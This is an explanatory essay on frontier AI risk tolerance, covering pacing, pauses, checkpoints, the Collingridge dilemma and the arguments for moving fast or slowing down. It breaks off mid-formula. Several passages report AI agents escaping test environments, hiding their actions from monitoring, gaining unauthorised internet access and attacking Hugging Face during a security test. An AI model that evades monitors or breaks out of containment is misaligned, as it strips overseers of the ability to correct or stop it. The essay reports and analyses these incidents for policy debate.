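# Risk tolerance in frontier AI: moving quickly, slowing down, and judging unknown risks

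## What is being decided, and in what terms?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model is a single system that can write, program, translate, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. They begin with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict a vast amount of text and other data. They then shape its behaviour and improve its skills. All of this requires compute, meaning chips and the processing they supply. Nobody can tell from a new model's design what it will be able to do, so its developers have to train it and test it, and the tests miss some of its abilities.

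Developers and governments have to decide how fast frontier AI development should go, and on what conditions, before they know how dangerous the next model will be. Their decision depends partly on their risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a person, company or society is willing to bear for a given benefit. The benefits they hope for include new medicines, faster science and less poverty.

The harms fall into a few categories. Misuse is harm that people do with a model's help, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer correct or shut down. Economic and political disruption is harm that models may do while working as their makers intended, for instance by putting many people out of work at once or giving a small group great power over everyone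 else. The most extreme harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

In its narrow sense, risk means that the odds are known. A gambler who bets on one number in European roulette, for example, has a 1 in 37 chance of winning.

Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. For example, a couple who want to buy a house near a crumbling cliff may hear from one surveyor that it will stand for a century and from another that it will stand for twenty years, and both surveyors may have respectable models of the coast. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, adds that people may also disagree about how to value the outcomes, which is separate from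 any disagreement about forecasts.

Ignorance means that nobody has thought of a possible outcome. Families who bought refrigerators in the 1950s could worry about electric shocks or a leak in the kitchen, but not about the ozone layer, because chemists didn't work out until 1974 that the coolant might destroy it.

Frontier AI involves all of these. A developer can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests on a fixed test. This comes close to ordinary risk, though the figure applies only to the test, not to a determined attacker. No such count exists for the chance that a future model escapes control, and estimates rest on rival theories of how the systems will behave. Developers also face ignorance in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI set teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to break out of the closed environments in which it trains and tests them. According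 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Because the engineers already considered escape a risk, they knew roughly where to look for routes they had missed, but they would have no such guide for an unfamiliar kind of harm.

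### How large a risk, and whether to bear it

Risk assessment means estimating how large a risk is, and risk acceptance means deciding whether to bear it. Two patients who are told that an operation kills one person in fifty may both believe the figure and still choose differently, and better measurement would not settle their difference. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or add safeguards. Setting the threshold requires deciding how much risk to accept, and applying it requires assessing whether a given model exceeds that level.

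Public arguments about AI often mix questions of acceptance with questions of assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. That is a question of acceptance, which no laboratory test can answer. An example of a question of assessment is whether a particular model could help a novice make a pathogen, which people cannot settle by voting.

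The people who assess a risk can end up deciding how much of it others accept. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, set a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Everyone who relied on the limit accepted a larger risk than they knew. Something similar could happen with frontier AI, because the companies that build the models also hold much of the evidence about them. The companies do not pool this evidence. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

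An assessment of AI also differs from the surgeon's figure because the risk changes with what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the picture of AI as a throw of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He is surely right about this. A claim that AI carries "a ten per cent risk" is incomplete until the speaker adds what developers and governments are doing in the meantime. Amodei also claims that the right choices can make the risks very small, but that does not follow. Developers would have to know which choices are right and make them in time.

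### From no special limits to a ban

The options form a rough scale, from the most permissive to the strictest.

| Option | What a developer may do | What holds the developer back |
|---|---|---|
| No special limits | Build and release models under the general law | Lawsuits, ordinary regulators, customers |
| Proceed with tests and safeguards | Build at its own speed, while testing each model and guarding against the dangers found | A bad test result |
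| Pacing | Build, but no faster than an agreed rate | The rate, even when every test goes well |
| Checkpoint | Build up to a stated level, and pass it only after showing adequate safeguards | Failure to show them |
| Timed moratorium | Nothing of the stated kind until a set date | The calendar |
| Ban until safety is shown | Nothing of the stated kind, with no date for the end | The lack of convincing proof |

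The burden of proof shifts to the developer further down the table. Work near the top continues unless somebody shows a danger, while work at a checkpoint or under a ban stops unless the developer shows that it is safe. "Pause" can describe several rows, because it means halting a stated activity either for a set time or until someone meets a condition.

The United States Congress remained highly tolerant of AI risk through 2025 and most of 2026. Its Republican leaders focused on innovation and made no major push for safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Members' views have since become more varied. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds members of both parties behind bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk-based framework. It also finds some bipartisan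 support for banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Amodei's preferred option is pacing, which he distinguishes sharply from pausing. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will try one form of pacing, in which it trains a model that advances the frontier and then waits 14 days before using it in research meant to improve later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, with less and less human involvement. If each generation of models takes 140 days to produce the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by a tenth. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the same wait would double it. The rule therefore causes little delay now and would have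 a larger effect as self-improvement sped up, provided that the company did not simply continue the same research with the previous model, which might be nearly as good.

A checkpoint needs a yardstick, because somebody must be able to say when a developer has reached the line. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the criteria at the first threshold concentrate on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Its main candidate for the yardstick is perplexity, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports as a proposal of the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of *N* words, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came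 *i*-th, and compute

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, as long as companies measure it on the same text and none has trained on that text. But it tracks general ability rather than danger. Two models with equal perplexity may differ greatly in what later training has taught them to do, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

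When models are checked also matters. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. A draft Senate bill would go further by letting Washington block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But a check at release would have come too late to stop a research model at OpenAI from gaining limited internet access in September 2026. Amodei would have companies assess the risks before each training run and before they use a model internally, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

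Actual measures seldom fit one row of the table. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay resembles both a timed moratorium and a checkpoint, because the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Smaller research runs continue throughout. The delay also binds only Anthropic, and a mild rule that applies to every developer may slow the frontier more than a strict one that a single firm imposes on itself.

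### The Collingridge dilemma

Whichever option people favour, they have to choose when to adopt it, and acting early and acting late both have drawbacks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. They learn more as it spreads, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). A town council in 1900 could have kept cars off its streets with a by-law, but it had no way to foresee smog or out-of-town supermarkets. By 1970 the council could see both, but people had bought houses that they could reach only by car.

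A government may understand a danger well and still be unable to control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the capacity to intervene into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, and a government may lack any of these. Legal scholars also speak of a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The term is unrelated to pacing as a policy.

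*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) questions whether the usual advice to wait for more information suits technologies that spread quickly and set off chains of effects. Suppose a widely used automated share-trading tool has a hidden flaw. A regulator who acts early, on thin evidence, may prevent the damage, but one who waits for full evidence may find that the flaw now affects so many firms and markets that no available measure would work.

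Frontier AI is becoming entrenched, though how far this has gone is debatable and people can still obstruct it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, and its many investors will care about a delay. But in the same month, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. Since nobody can foresee the consequences, he wanted people to make decisions they could recover from if they were wrong. He recommended keeping several technical options open, moving in small steps, and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cost little to fix. When people cannot tell in advance what a correction would cost, he recommended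 the option with low fixed costs, because they would lose less by abandoning it. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and found these features in nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

AI data centres fit much of that description. The models fit it less well, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon. But once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot withdraw the model because anyone may have kept a copy.

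This remedy depends on learning from error, which works only if somebody is still able to learn afterwards. That limit matters more for AI than for high-rise flats. People who think the next few models can do no more than local damage can cite Collingridge in support of releasing them step by step and correcting as they go. People who think one of those models could cause an existential catastrophe can also cite him, because he held that we should avoid decisions we cannot take incrementally. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before a harm is proven, is a different response to the same lack of knowledge. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in its direction, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail against those with more power.

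### Chronology, March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: an open letter asks AI laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight.
- November 2023: governments including those of the United States and China sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England.
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
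- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.
- July 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body to test frontier models.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman agrees with him, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* recalls.
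- September 2026: OpenAI pauses the training of its most capable models after the research model's escape attempt.
- 29 September 2026: the White House and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on superintelligence.
- 1 October 2026: OpenAI resumes training.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in elections in which, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of voters.
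- 25 November 2026: leading Democrats demand new restrictions on AI after reports of alarm inside the companies, as Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei discloses Anthropic's training delay and sets out five principles for a federal law.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people.

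## What is the case for moving quickly?

People who want frontier AI to advance quickly disagree about whether it needs rules of its own. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted none. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder, and he listed the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies. Amodei took a milder position, favoring speed with safeguards. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft. It proposed that independent testers check the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a release. He also wanted regulators to approve AI-made medicines faster.

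The two sides also mean different things by "fast". In July 2026 AI researchers and others signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that society may need "the option to buy time" if AI begins to automate AI research (the text was reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observes that most signatories want better medicine and science at least as soon as their opponents do, but fear a sudden leap far beyond that. Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. So two people who want the same speed may take opposite sides because they expect different things to happen if nobody intervenes.

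### The benefits that delay would cost

The simplest argument for speed is about the people who are waiting:

1. More capable AI will bring cures, discoveries and higher incomes sooner.
2. Some people will die or stay poor if these arrive later.
3. Therefore slowing AI does harm, and anyone who proposes it must show that the harm is worth bearing.

Andreessen held the strongest form of this view. Many people who worry about AI accept the first premise, including Anthropic, which wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects AI to do enormous good for science and healthcare.

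The most striking results so far are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. Zvi's *AI #189* counts 90 of the top 500 open problems among them and puts the average budget at three hours of computing per question. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. By 26 November, Zvi's *AI #196* treated it as settled and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

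Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is finished once someone has checked it, whereas a drug has to go through trials in people. Amodei says a candidate drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He expects AI to produce more and better candidates, and wants agencies to decide now when a simulation can replace an animal test. These are forecasts, but AI has already produced some results in medicine. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found that radiologists who used AI detected 29 per cent more breast cancers with 44 per cent less scan reading. In a 2025 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that researchers had designed with AI, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks while those on a placebo lost about 20, but only 71 people took part. Both results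 came from specialised systems, so a halt to training the largest general-purpose models would not have affected them.

Productivity gains from AI have often been smaller than people believed. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and let them use AI on about half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote in September 2026 that companies where AI writes nearly all the code release software only moderately faster, and that the gain to users remains unclear. Some demonstrations also need closer scrutiny. In May 2026 Google claimed that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal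 Technology*, pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, and had not reported checking whether the agents copied existing work.

The gains may be larger inside AI companies. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though the estimate rests partly on data outsiders cannot see. Faster progress in AI helps patients only if it produces something useful.

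This record weakens the argument that delay is harmful because AI is beneficial. If clinical trials and slow adoption are what hold the benefits back, a six-month delay at the frontier may postpone them by much less than six months. Businesses have hardly begun to use the models they already have, and Mint's columnist still has to demand a human to sort out a failed bank transfer. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi quotes, adds that slowing AI would mostly postpone its benefits, while a catastrophe could destroy them. That is fair for humanity's long-run future, but the loss is also permanent for a patient who dies during the delay. Weighing such deaths against the risk of catastrophe requires a separate calculation.

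### Learning by use

Some faults appear only when people use a system. If developers release weak systems early, the faults do limited damage, and engineers learn what to fix before stronger systems arrive. If developers held everything back, people would have less experience with AI when they needed it most. OpenAI has long defended gradual release on these grounds.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real use before its makers can correct the failures. Collecting this experience takes time, and people may not want to have systems tested on them. The need to learn from use is therefore a reason to release systems, but also to expect that good ones cannot be rushed.

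The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the argument. It was a fairly small failure that taught developers and governments a lot, but they learned it late. Zvi recounts that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* adds that OpenAI and other companies disclosed further escapes weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only because independent researchers had found them. The airline industry would not have become safe if it had reported its near misses this way.

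Moving quickly can also leave too little time to learn. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, points out that gaps between models used to give researchers months to probe each one and to strengthen other people's defences. He expects that, once AI automates its own development, improvements that used to take three to six months could come every day. His forecast may be far too high, but the problem would arise at much lower speeds. If engineers need three months to understand a failure and a new generation arrives every month, they will always be studying a system that its makers have already replaced. Like Collingridge's remedy, learning by use also fails when the mistake is an existential catastrophe, because nobody could apply the lesson afterwards.

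A version of the argument applies to laws. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, and binding rules once there was evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this timetable could not work. Almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and California's fairly light transparency law, and Amodei himself expected powerful AI within one or two years. Amodei partly concedes the point in his June essay, where he says that the time for binding rules has come and worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

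### Defence

A model that can find weaknesses in software for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. The owner has some advantages, such as access to the source code and the ability to repair it. If defenders get capable models in time, they can fix the weaknesses before attackers use them. On this view, developers should build such models quickly and give them to defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have outdone human experts for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly tools of defence. Recent models have had similar successes. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI detected a major flaw in the programming language Java in November 2026, and that Oracle issued a repair.

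Finding a flaw is often easier than getting everyone to repair it. In October, a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, one day before the repair was ready. Zvi thought it likely, in *AI #191*, that many small sites would never recover. He writes in *AI #195* that the rush to install repairs in November itself crashed some systems. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Encryption may need the largest repair. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that, after recent advances, leading technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, codes that should resist a quantum computer.

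Biological attacks are harder to defend against because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed overnight. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at those points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Zvi reports that the United States adopted a national policy on such screening in November.

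The defence argument supports giving defenders a head start, which means withholding the model from everyone else for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access may help in the short run, but they expect openly published models to catch up within months. The argument is less useful against loss of control, because better-protected computers would help contain a model that disobeys instructions but wouldn't make it more likely to follow them.

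### Concentration of power

Whoever enforces a strict limit on AI must know who is training what, and must be able to permit some developers and refuse others. Large companies can afford the lawyers and tests better than small ones, and officials rarely give powers back. Opponents conclude that strict limits would leave a few companies and states in control of AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control openly published models and even paid access to strong ones. Later technologies would give it reasons to extend that control. They recall that the American government restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode is a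 good example of a government overestimating a danger, although encryption software could not act on its own.

Staff at the federal centre for AI safety, a Commerce Department division meant to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which gives the objection some support. If the White House could also decide which models to allow, it might use that power against a company it disliked. Amodei's proposal tries to prevent this by limiting the blocking power to four named dangers and adding protections against political favouritism.

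Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. This lobbying does not quite fit the common suspicion that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. A company that expected audits to protect its position would have less reason to fight them, although it may hope for easier rules elsewhere.

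Hammond responds that a race without coordination could concentrate power more than any licensing office, because a company whose AI improved itself might leave its rivals and its own government behind. Mint's columnist doubts that anyone could stay ahead, since the lead changes often, employees move between companies, and followers would probably catch up in a month or two. The fear of a powerful licensing office and the fear of a dominant company both deserve weight, but courts and legislatures have some experience restraining officials and none restraining a company with a decisive lead in AI.

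### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest case against special restraint in April 2025, in an essay that appeared as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, as opposed to a new and superintelligent species. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A new AI capability changes the economy only after people build products with it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. This takes decades.
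2. Slow change gives society time to notice harms and adapt.
3. Attempts to stop capabilities from spreading are costly and leaky, because rivals soon match them.
4. Governments should therefore promote useful adoption and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that resilience matters because many effects will surprise everyone. In May 2026 they described a government intervention as "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the usual democratic process. They argued that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider voluntary tests before release fairly mild and licences for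 models much more serious. They also doubt that licences would work, because AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium for inspectors to monitor.

The most important change concerns recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. In September he went further, writing that people could lose control if AI development became a closed loop, and that regulating this loop would be better than limiting compute or superintelligence. The loop is also what Amodei and OpenAI most want to slow. Narayanan disagrees with them mainly about how likely it is. He expects that people will still be needed for the tasks between tasks, which are hard to specify and hand over.

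The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology view of jobs but rejects its view of danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) notes that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and economic growth was about average, which he found consistent with an ordinary technology. But AI develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, and he thinks this can justify extraordinary government action. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that some of the normal-technology essay's predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will.

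Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a criminal with a capable model does not have to wait for banks to reorganise their departments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI itself was running, so that attack did not depend on anyone adopting them either. Resilience would help in such cases, but a government that neglects resilience cannot cite it as a reason to forgo restraint, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record on resilience is poor.

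### The position of the US administration

President Trump wants American AI development to continue at full speed. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he sees AI as a central contest with China and regulation as a threat to American dominance. In September his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States cannot pause because China will not. That month, Trump told a technology conference that fears of an AI takeover were "all a hoax". He agreed that "we have to be careful", but said this did not mean stopping an industry. According to Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a more relaxed position than even Chinese leader Xi Jinping's.

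His administration's policy is less permissive than his speeches. By June its plans to vet models had dismayed companies that had counted on being left alone. Some missed Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Testing remains voluntary. In November the president's AI task force advised agencies to encourage companies to report more security incidents by limiting their legal liability for twelve months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg.

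On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The administration has thus accepted part of the case for safeguards without accepting any of the case for slowing down. The accord gives the government no legal power to stop a company whose audit goes badly.

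### Divisions within the industry

The heads of the leading companies no longer agree about speed. Amodei and Altman both support pacing. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that AI progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that American competitive pressure does not justify recklessness. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

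Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown that month. In November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much closer to the companies that want one. Wang warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and said a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". He did not say how fast the industry should go, and Zuckerberg could accept stronger safeguards without agreeing to slow down alongside his rivals. But it is hard to see how Meta could leave an industry-wide path without some coordination.

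## What is the case for slowing or stopping?

Most people who want to slow frontier AI share the hopes of those who want to speed it up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and still concludes that developers must slow down. The argument for restraint is about control, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers are learning to make AI more capable faster than they are learning to understand and oversee it.
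2. A sufficiently capable system that nobody properly understands or oversees could cause an existential catastrophe, which nobody could put right afterwards.
3. The research that might prevent this takes time, even if AI does most of it.
4. So the speed of development should depend on what developers have shown about safety, and not on how fast they are able to go.

The heads of the companies largely accept the first premise. Amodei says that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis warned in July that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding. The second premise is much harder to support, because nobody has observed such a system.

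Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that anyone who admits humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing AI down, yet still opposes slowing down, is planning to die in those scenarios. This is a good challenge, but an opponent can accept it and still believe that slowing down would do more harm in all the other scenarios. Carlsmith lists several ways it might. International limits could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Clumsy limits could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up unused during a halt and then reach an unprepared society all at once. He allows that these harms could outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

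His argument therefore most strongly supports what he calls "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence arrives. To justify slowing down today, one would also have to argue that the evidence is already strong enough, or that waiting for better evidence would leave too little time to act on it.

The fourth step also assumes that somebody can show a model to be safe. If no test could show this, the rule amounts to a permanent ban, and if an easy test is enough, it restrains nobody. People who accept the whole argument can therefore support very different policies.

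### What the proposals ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter asking for a six-month halt, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a short statement on superintelligence, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among many others. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, has the signatures of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei's essay came out that September.

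| Proposal | What it would restrain | For how long | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The calendar, with shared safety rules ready by then |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | All work towards superintelligence, worldwide | No set period | A far deeper understanding of how to build it safely |
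| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set period | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, plus strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow automated AI research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of capability gains, but not training as such | As long as safety work needs to keep up | Outside evaluators' confirmation that a company has taken enough time |

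No leading laboratory announced a halt after the 2023 letter, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company four months later. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, and studying their alignment was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is fair for laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted governments to build institutions for overseeing AI, and legislators did not need a stronger model for that. Given how long California took to pass even a light transparency law, an early start would have been useful.

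Amodei now regards the models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the danger if they gained a year or two before AI reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect much less from that time. They think engineers grow a modern AI system by training it and cannot choose the goals it ends up with. They also think that methods that work on a system too weak to escape may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and that there would be no second attempt.

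People who want to slow down and people who want to stop disagree mainly about whether lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones. If they do, stopping everything would deprive safety researchers of the systems they most need to study. Carlsmith similarly complains that plans for an indefinite shutdown tend to neglect the alignment research that a halt is supposed to make time for. If the lessons do not carry over, slowing down postpones the disaster without making it less likely. All the evidence so far comes from systems that could not have taken over the world, so it cannot settle the question.

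The superintelligence statement would forbid only systems that do not exist yet, so it would not affect any existing model. But developers cannot tell before a training run what it will produce, so in practice enforcers would have to set the limit well below superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and propose a very low limit, with international monitoring of anyone who holds more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

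The July letter is the mildest of the five. Its signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but do not ask anyone to use them yet. This helps explain how the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI could both sign. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories' comments differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, while Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

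Amodei's plan has three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have and let them publish their findings without editorial control. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. American firms would need an antitrust exemption to do this. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian states, perhaps over a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and calls barely possible. Infobae objected that Anthropic had committed itself only to admitting evaluators, which does not amount to slowing down. The objection was accurate in September, but Anthropic has since postponed its next large training run.

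### AI that does AI research

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. ABC News reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

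The code figure is the company's own, and it is easy to misread. Writing code is only part of research. People also decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

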